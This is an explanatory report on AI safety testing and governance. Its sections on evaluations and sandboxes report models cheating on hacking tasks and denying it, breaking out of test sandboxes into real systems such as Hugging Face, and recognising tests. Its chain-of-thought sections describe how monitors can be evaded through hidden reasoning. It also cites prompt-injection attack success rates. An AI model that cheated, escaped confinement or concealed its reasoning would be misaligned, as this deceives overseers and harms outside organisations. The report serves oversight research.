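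A well-run service still looks like the best of the three for a team without safety expertise, because it requires the least from them. An automatic test comes next, if somebody can interpret an odd result. Guidance alone has the weakest support, although a team needs some guidance to run a test properly.

### When anyone can download the weights

The ranking changes when a developer releases a model's weights openly. Anyone can then fine-tune a copy on their own computers, where the original developer cannot inspect the data or block the result, and the safeguards in the developer's service no longer apply. The developer can still publish guidance with the model. It can also release the test's questions and scoring software, but it can't make anyone run the test.

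Qi and colleagues suggest using the licence to require a safety test before anyone releases a modified version. This would give honest companies a reason to run the test, but the original developer would struggle to find and pursue companies that skipped it. Qi and colleagues also showed that someone acting in bad faith can train a model to pass the test while hiding the damage. They call for more research on how to build models whose safeguards are hard to remove.

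For now, the makers of fine-tuning software may be best able to help developers who use open models. Qi and colleagues propose training tools that add refusal examples by default. The same tools could compare the model's refusals before and after training and show a warning if they had weakened. Like warnings about insecure code, this would reach developers who had never thought to check. They could ignore the warning or switch it off, but they would at least know that training had weakened the model's refusals.

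## Evaluations and red teaming run from written instructions

A start-up that fine-tunes a model mainly needs to know whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The companies that build the most advanced models also need to know what a model could do for somebody who got past its refusals, which they test with dangerous-capability evaluations. These companies have codified much of the work, so testers can often get the tasks and scoring software ready-made, but the person running the test still has to make decisions at each stage.

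### From a threat to a verdict

An evaluation starts with a threat, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers. The developer has to decide how skilled to assume the criminal is, because a model that greatly helps a beginner may not help an experienced gang at all.

Testers can't have a model attack a real hospital, so they choose tasks to stand in for the attack. Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks of this general kind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July 2026, and some of those may have no known solution. A model scores zero whether the task it fails is impossible or just hard, so someone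 has to check that a solution exists before drawing conclusions from the failures.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. OpenAI runs ExploitGym without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its products, to measure the model's underlying ability. The tester also decides which tools the model gets, how long it may work and how many attempts it has.

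A computer can score the result by checking the flag, but a model may obtain the flag without doing the hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The public version of ExploitGym also checks that the model exploited the intended weakness. OpenAI's internal version did not, so a model that had looked up the answer could still pass. Somebody has to read the transcripts to judge what such a pass shows about the model's abilities. It may exaggerate the model's skill at the task while revealing a different, more worrying skill.

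Finally, people have to turn the scores into a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability, each of which calls for stronger safeguards. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, and top management can accept or reject the recommendation. They have to judge whether solving, say, 60% of the practice tasks means a model could help somebody attack a hospital.

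### One model, two results

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, published an experiment on hijacking AI assistants. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did jobs such as handling email, where an attacker can hide instructions in a message. The strongest attack that came with the test suite worked 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks, and the best one worked 81% of the time on the same model. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

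A company that ran the original suite exactly as instructed could have truthfully reported that its assistant resisted almost nine in ten attacks. Tests for dangerous abilities also have this weakness.

The set-up can also change how a model behaves. After one of its models broke into outside systems during testing in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Both rates are useful, because the lower one applies to something close to the product that customers use and the higher one to the model that researchers work with before release. But a tester whose only instruction is "run the test" might use the ChatGPT set-up and pass the lower rate to colleagues who are about to run the model without that set-up.

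Companies know about this problem. Some of the safety policies that METR compared include commitments to full elicitation, although Anthropic has admitted missing some of the steps. A policy can set a minimum, such as ten attempts per task with a web browser and a code editor, but a rule for when to stop is harder to write because a tester can always try another tool or a longer run. To judge that further effort would be pointless, testers need experience of what has worked on similar models.

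### Red teams that work from a list

Red teaming should depend less on fixed steps, since its purpose is to find weaknesses that nobody has listed. Many teams start from a taxonomy, a sorted list of possible harms that suggests where to look. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team AI models or work closely with those who do. In some of the interviewees' workplaces, red teaming had come to consist entirely of working through a list.

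One interviewee checked a chatbot that comments on people's social media posts. Each of the four team members was responsible for a set of keywords, and their meetings covered only those keywords. Another interviewee received four to five thousand sensitive terms from government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. Both followed their instructions, but neither procedure would catch a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without using a banned word.

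The interviewees often had only a vague idea of the rationale. When the researchers asked whom they were trying to protect, one said teenagers, another said people who are quick to believe others, and a third said only the company's own customers. More than half had been doing the work for less than a year.

Some of the testing was mostly for show. One interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In another project, testers found they could interfere with a weather-prediction system to produce false disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might be good publicity, then angrily ordered the team to stop. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

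Michael Feffer and colleagues had raised this suspicion in a 2024 paper, asking in its title whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Ren and colleagues offer an explanation from organisational research. When nobody can easily tell whether a practice works, organisations tend to focus on the process and lose sight of its purpose. Timing makes this worse. Eleven interviewees said red teaming came after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding means an expensive delay.

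Understanding would have solved only some of these problems. The weather team understood what it had found but had no power to make anyone fix it, like the junior doctor in England who put in central lines wearing only gloves. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Knowing the system well can even narrow the search. One researcher said testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers expect them.

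The study has limits. The researchers found many interviewees through other interviewees, and they did not measure how many harms teams missed when they kept to their lists. All the interviewees worked in China, where a chatbot that repeats a banned phrase can get its owner into trouble with the government, so keyword lists are probably more common there than elsewhere. But managers everywhere like tests that finish on time, so the pressure to stay within a list is unlikely to be unique to China.

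### What a shared protocol is good for

Improvised tests make models hard to compare. If one company gives its model ten attempts and a browser while another gives its model one attempt and no tools, the scores don't show which model is more dangerous. Because the UK institute had tested all five models, it could say that all five cheated. Feffer and colleagues thought that a lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards was undermining red teaming, which is an argument for codifying it further.

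Written material also lets more people take part. Ren and colleagues cite a study by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates helped non-experts become better red teamers. Their participation matters because specialists may not know how ordinary users behave. For example, psychologists advising the makers of a therapy chatbot suggested standard questionnaires, but users found them confusing or annoying when the chatbot asked the questions.

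An outside standard can also strengthen a weak team's position. One interviewee tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes, and its early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. The team was under a lot of pressure as a result, but managers who wanted to sell the app could not simply tell the testers to be less harsh.

A sensible compromise is to run a fixed set of tests for comparison and reserve time for testers to go beyond it. Managers would have to protect that time, because the fixed tests give them a score to report, while a week of free exploration may produce nothing.

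### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or at least suspects that it is in a test, has become common in the newest models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that when the institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

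Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the situations it treats as real, and never in those it treats as tests. If it treats 96 out of 100 test scenarios as tests, testers will see it misbehave in about 1.2% of the scenarios (0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012). Users who give it the same kind of task could see misbehaviour 25 times as often. Even if the testers followed every instruction, repeating the test a thousand times would not bring their estimate closer to the rate in real use, because repetition only reduces random error.

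Given the 96% figure, a developer can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. The figure does not mean that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility without acting on it, and it may also wonder about tests during ordinary work.

Fixed tests are affected most, because their scenarios stay the same while models get better at spotting what is artificial about them. AIAIAI.FYI advises software builders to make the data and tool responses in their tests realistic, because inconsistencies can show the model that it is being tested. This advice is hard to turn into steps because a tester has to guess what would look odd to the model, perhaps a company with only three employees or an inbox in which every email arrived on the same day. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and while its own staff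 use them, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

Models can make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. In one of Anthropic's hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, in which case its plan would be "NOT okay". It dismissed this possibility, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. It was in fact on the real internet, and 2026 was the correct year.

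### An isolated test that was online

That exercise was one of several Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. But the test machines were connected to the internet, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models got into the real systems of three organisations in six runs. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company. The model attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

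Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and does not say which of them was responsible for checking the connection. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July while reviewing 141,006 test runs, a review prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI. The two victims it could initially reach had noticed nothing. *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* adds a case from January 2026, also on a partner's misconfigured system, so the problem probably went unnoticed for about half a year.

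Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It does not describe anyone skipping a written check. The procedure seems to have had no step for confirming that the machines were offline, which makes this a design failure.

The incident happened even though people at both companies knew why a hacking test needs isolation. Each company could assume that the other had isolated the test. Somebody with no security training could probably have found the internet connection by trying to open a web page from the test machine. This supports Gawande's argument that even experts need checklists.

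### A sandbox that had passed its checks

OpenAI's case was harder to prevent with a simple check. The company ran its hacking tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it had tested and validated. But its models found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test.

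Staff had several chances to catch the problem earlier. An internal team saw a model with forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team fixed the weaknesses it had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realise how significant the models' earlier behaviour was, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company detected the later activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after models first got unintended access to the internet.

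The June decision is the clearest sign that understanding mattered. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the staff may have thought the alert was a normal result of the test. A written guide can help people trace an alert to its source, but to recognize that a test has exceeded its limits, they also need to know why those limits exist. Anthropic had a similar problem when reviewing the exercises it uses to train models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

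OpenAI also had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Testers have a good reason to switch off filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide the model's ability, but this doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches. A team that knows the rule "run capability tests without safeguards" but not the reason for it could easily switch off both.

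### The rules that followed

Anthropic wrote practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, and asked all of these organisations to commit to them. Testers should confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They should also monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope. Anthropic says it now follows the same practices.

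Two of the rules would be puzzling without an explanation. One tells testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because models that get stuck tend to look for a way around the task. The other tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the recommended wording still works, but the other is false and encourages the model to treat real computers as part of the test. Anthropic gives the reason for the first rule alongside it, and its account of the incidents explains the second. A tester who had read only the second rule might think the two sentences meant the same thing and use whichever sounded more natural.

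The UK's AI Security Institute changed its procedures after models took action against real people in a few of its own test runs. It had deliberately given the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack.

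In August OpenAI made reasoning monitors compulsory for tests in which its more capable models use tools. It also now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Staff who don't understand an alert should therefore stop the run, whereas in June they let it continue.

The August changes did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions", as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most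 capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline environments for training and testing. On 18 November the company published a fuller set of rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Models now train without live internet access, and monitors cover everything the most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Each model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before public release. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is working on a framework to "codify these practices".

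OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop too. This addresses the September failure, when the monitors worked but the shutdown didn't. It would not have helped in June, when staff saw the alert and chose to let the run continue. OpenAI depends on the 30-minute rule and the automatic pause for that kind of mistake.

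Other companies could copy several of these rules without much expertise, including checking that a test machine is offline and pausing when in doubt. Testing the sandbox itself is harder to copy. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its environments are impossible to breach. A smaller developer could run the same test with a weaker model, few tools and little time. If that model failed to escape, the developer would record a pass, even though a stronger model might still get out.

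## The rule against rewarding a model's written reasoning

OpenAI's reasoning monitors can catch misbehaviour only if a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, reflects what the model is doing. To keep that text reliable, OpenAI and Anthropic both try to follow a one-line rule: nothing that scores a model during training should take its reasoning into account. Anthropic knew the reason for the rule but still broke it by accident at least twice.

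### Why a grader should not see the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The grader can be a short program that checks the answer or another AI model that judges the work.

Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. It writes in its reasoning that the fault is too hard to find, so it will rewrite the tests instead, and then does so. A grader that sees only the test results gives full marks, but anyone who reads the reasoning can tell what happened. A grader that also reads the reasoning gives a lower score. The model can then raise its score by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If training teaches it to do the second, it will keep cheating and people will no longer be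 able to tell from its reasoning.

OpenAI has caught real cheating of this kind by giving a monitor access to a coding model's reasoning as well as its actions. The model had found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all of its training tasks.

Well-meaning people can easily break the rule. Graders usually do better with more information, so an engineer might show a grader the model's reasoning to improve the grading.

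### Three lapses at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes sending Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asking how far training might have made the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), harder to monitor. Anthropic (2025) admitted in its report that these questions exposed misunderstandings among its staff. A 2026 analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, suggests that the company had not clearly decided whether it wanted to protect the reasoning.

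Anthropic said that METR's work had sped up some changes to its practices. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it stopped using parts of its earlier training that could have penalised unwanted content in the reasoning. In the system card for Opus 4.5 (the technical report that came with the model), Anthropic said that its reinforcement learning did not reward or penalise the model's reasoning.

The system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, disclosed that a technical error had let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, with a disproportionate share late in training. All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* said that the company did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look any particular way.

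In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) revealed a much larger error. The reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gave no percentages for them. The April report repeats February's assurance almost word for word, but adds "generally".

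METR had also reviewed the February report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does not mention the exposed reasoning. Outsiders who ask questions can learn that two teams disagree about a rule, but they are less likely to find a bug that the company has missed. METR did recommend red-teaming the process that scans training tasks for problems, which might have exposed the gap.

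### How much the errors mattered

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The effect may have been small. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total, for example, gives the same score whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand. But in some of the affected episodes, the grader was a preference model, an AI model that scores answers by how good they seem, which could easily give a lower score when Mythos Preview's reasoning included a plan to cut corners.

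Anthropic's safety argument did not depend heavily on its models' written reasoning. In February the company had written that it had "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. Redwood Research accepts that protecting the reasoning was therefore not a top priority, and does not treat the errors as typical of the care Anthropic takes in its safety work. The errors would matter more at a company that relied heavily on reading its models' reasoning. OpenAI counts such monitoring among its main layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review.

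Anthropic did use the reasoning to support a narrower claim, that if a model's reasoning never mentions a topic, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step thinking about it. Researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that it solved mathematics problems just as well, so the original wording probably held no hidden code. That test can't detect whether a model has learned to leave embarrassing sentences out of its reasoning.

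Redwood was more worried about what the errors implied for future models, where a similar mistake could be far more serious. Anthropic partly agreed. In its April report, it also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security, and concluded that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

### What 100 samples would catch

Redwood thinks someone could have found the larger fault by reading exactly what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. On average, the sample would include eight faulty episodes. Reading 36 episodes would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

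The same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller fault. If 0.01% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 samples are all clean is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. An auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding a faulty episode. Redwood suggests focusing some of the auditing on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. Sampling each type of task separately could also help, because the smaller fault occurred only in requests for reports about misuse. If it affected most episodes of that type, ten samples from each type would probably have revealed it.

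Redwood's estimate is conditional on the reader having been told that the grader should not see the model's reasoning. Otherwise the reader could look at all eight faulty episodes and find nothing odd, and more samples would not help. The instruction "review 100 grader inputs" would therefore fail with a novice, but "confirm that the model's reasoning does not appear in the grader's input" would probably work, even if the novice had no idea why it mattered.

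### Testing the grader automatically

Software could check far more episodes than a person could. Redwood proposes taking a finished episode, altering only the reasoning, and seeing whether the grader's score changes. For example, the software could add a sentence to the reasoning saying the model invented the figures in a spreadsheet. If the score drops from 8 to 5, the grader has probably seen the reasoning. AI graders can give the same work different scores, so the software also has to run the grader on the unaltered episode several times and look for changes larger than the usual variation.

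An alarm from this test is more informative than a pass, because a grader that receives the reasoning can still pass if the particular sentence the software added doesn't affect its score, or affects it too rarely for the test to detect. A company could also have its software delete the reasoning before any grader receives the episode. This would protect the work of engineers who had never thought about the problem, as a software library does when it salts every password.

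Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty tasks fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses about systems they had not seen. Even if the work had taken ten times as long, its cost would have been small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

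### What was missing

Anthropic warned in its April report that supervising a model's reasoning during training can make later safety tests less reliable, so a lack of understanding at the company level does not explain the 2026 errors. Some of the engineers who built the faulty tasks may not have known about this risk, but an automatic check could have caught their mistakes anyway.

The main problem with Opus 4 was communication. Staff had different ideas about what the company wanted, so they could hardly follow the rule consistently. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had stated its aim clearly, but the training did not match it, so the two later errors were failures of execution.

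Redwood suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing this. Redwood calls this wild speculation, but it fits what Anthropic has disclosed. Anthropic examined its training tasks before using them and fixed numerous problems. It describes the examination as a search for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. A task could pass both checks and still show the reasoning to the grader.

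Anthropic therefore most likely lacked a check for this fault and a person responsible for running it. Redwood also argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the smaller error. Someone who treated that error as a sign of a wider weakness would have looked for the same fault in the other training tasks, and the larger error was in the same model.

### When the alarm goes off

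OpenAI built an automatic detector, ran it on its past training, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its recent models too, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, so even specialists following the subject closely could not detect the mistake from outside.

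OpenAI then had to work out whether it could still trust the models' reasoning. Its staff found no easily measurable difference in the scores when the grader could see the reasoning. A measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. They repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

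Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the models, but could have missed penalties on rare statements. If a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scores, and the grader marks down only those, the penalty affects 15 episodes in every million (0.015 × 0.001), too few to shift the average score noticeably. Over a very large training run, the model might still learn never to mention the subject. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to hide something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

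A team that installed such a detector without knowing its purpose would at least get a warning, but could easily misread it. The software would report that the grader gives lower scores when the reasoning mentions invented figures. To the team, that would look like a grader working correctly, so they might dismiss the warning or even be pleased.

Clear instructions to stop training, remove the reasoning from the grader's input, and restart from a version of the model saved before the fault could prevent this. If the model were already finished, the team could treat its reasoning as unreliable evidence and keep it out of the training data for later models until a specialist had investigated. These steps might waste time and money on a harmless fault, but people could follow them without understanding the danger. Deciding that a fault is harmless, as OpenAI tried to do, takes much more knowledge.

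### Following the rule may not be enough

Even if a company hides a model's reasoning from every grader, the model could still leave things out of that reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told the model to carry out a secret side task while a monitor watched. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. The accidental grading might have contributed to the drop, but Anthropic suggested two other possible causes.

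One route is inheritance, because Anthropic trains new models partly on the reasoning of older ones, and some of its early models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The other route starts in the reply itself, where its models sometimes write out their thinking. Graders are supposed to see the reply, so training can teach a model to tidy up its thinking there, and the habit may spread to the chain of thought. A Redwood researcher guesses that this second route has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did.

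Ordinary training settings may also affect whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks despite instructions not to. In one run they used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting behaviour, and the model's reasoning did not match its actions. The reasoning did match in a run without the penalty. Two runs cannot establish a general pattern. Still, an engineer could choose this setting for reasons unrelated to monitoring, and a detector that looks only for graders reading the reasoning would not flag it.

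## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is far more ambitious than the company's one-line rule about written reasoning, which its staff still broke. The policy tries to settle in advance how Anthropic will recognise dangers that no model yet poses, and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has since replaced it eight times. It keeps the old versions online and logs the changes, so outsiders can see which safety rules it could fix in advance and which it had to leave to judgement. Specialists wrote the policy, so inexperience doesn't explain their difficulties.

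### Rules with numbers in them

The original policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explains that it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

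Several rules were numerical. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, so doubling training efficiency doubles effective compute.) The tests had to give warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that only just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need to grow another 1.5-fold to become dangerous (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5). Testers also had to use 1% of compute for elicitation, and Anthropic's board approved the tests beforehand.

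A new employee could follow some of these rules without knowing the reasons for them. Keeping to the three-month interval, for example, only requires tracking dates. The sixfold buffer is also a specific number, but confirming it requires someone to predict what a model six times larger could do.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing how well a model works on its own, without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts, or chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

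The first shortfall, a missed testing deadline, was probably the least harmful, and an auditor who only checked dates would have caught it. Anthropic says its teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation, so the tests might have been worse if they had met the deadline.

An auditor with little knowledge of AI could also have found the changed tasks and the missing buffer by comparing the policy with the test records line by line. But that auditor could not have judged whether the new tasks were better than the old ones, as Anthropic believed, or whether a buffer calculation was sound.

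The missing elicitation would have been the hardest to spot, because the records would contain a completed test with a score. An auditor who saw only a low score would have no reason to doubt it unless they knew to ask how many attempts the model had.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The buffer shortfall differs from the other three because greater diligence would not have solved the problem. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so its staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. The fault was in the design of the rule, which required a measurement that nobody could reliably make, although on paper it looked like a failure of execution.

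### Replacing tests with arguments

Anthropic published version 2.0 alongside that disclosure and removed many of the specifics. It now had to make an affirmative case, an argument backed by evidence, that each model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds, rather than run tests fixed in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

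Testers now had to put as much effort into elicitation as they expected from a real adversary, instead of using 1% of compute for it. An informal estimate of how further progress would affect the results replaced the sixfold buffer.

These changes make sense to somebody who knows the purpose of the old rules. A new elicitation technique could make a fixed share of compute far too little or far more than necessary. But a newcomer can follow an instruction to use 1% of its compute, whereas matching an adversary's effort requires knowing who the adversary is and what they could do. A company can also satisfy the new rule too easily by assuming that its adversaries are incompetent.

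The second edition did include a useful default for people who were unsure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI's later rule about pausing a test after an unexplained alert works the same way. Anthropic says it took this approach when it could not tell whether its models had passed a threshold, and it first switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

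Some of the smaller revisions reduced what Anthropic had to do. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In version 2.2, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. The change took effect the same month Anthropic first applied ASL-3.

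Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping them, rather than from the few employees capable of stealing it. That may be right, but a company would make the same edit whether it was correcting an excessive rule or lowering a standard it was about to miss. The changelog alone doesn't show which happened, so a reader has to judge the argument about insiders.

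### What version 3.0 stopped promising

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting them alone.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development or release in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

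Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks developers for a strong argument that, for example, nobody could use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. It concedes that this "creates a challenge", because developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. A company with little expertise could have worked through the old lists, but it may not be able to tell whether its own argument is good.

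Two new kinds of document took over some of the policy's functions. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic grades in public but does not treat as binding. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

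This is a better goal than "improve red teaming" because Anthropic has to beat the outsiders' discoveries. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

### Five wordings of one threshold

The threshold for automated research shows why Anthropic had trouble settling on definitions. The worry is that AI will speed up the development of better AI until dangerous abilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.0, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. Five months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split it in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

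By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply even the lower level. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

In version 3.0, Anthropic introduced a definition that seemed more exact, based on whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI's abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later.

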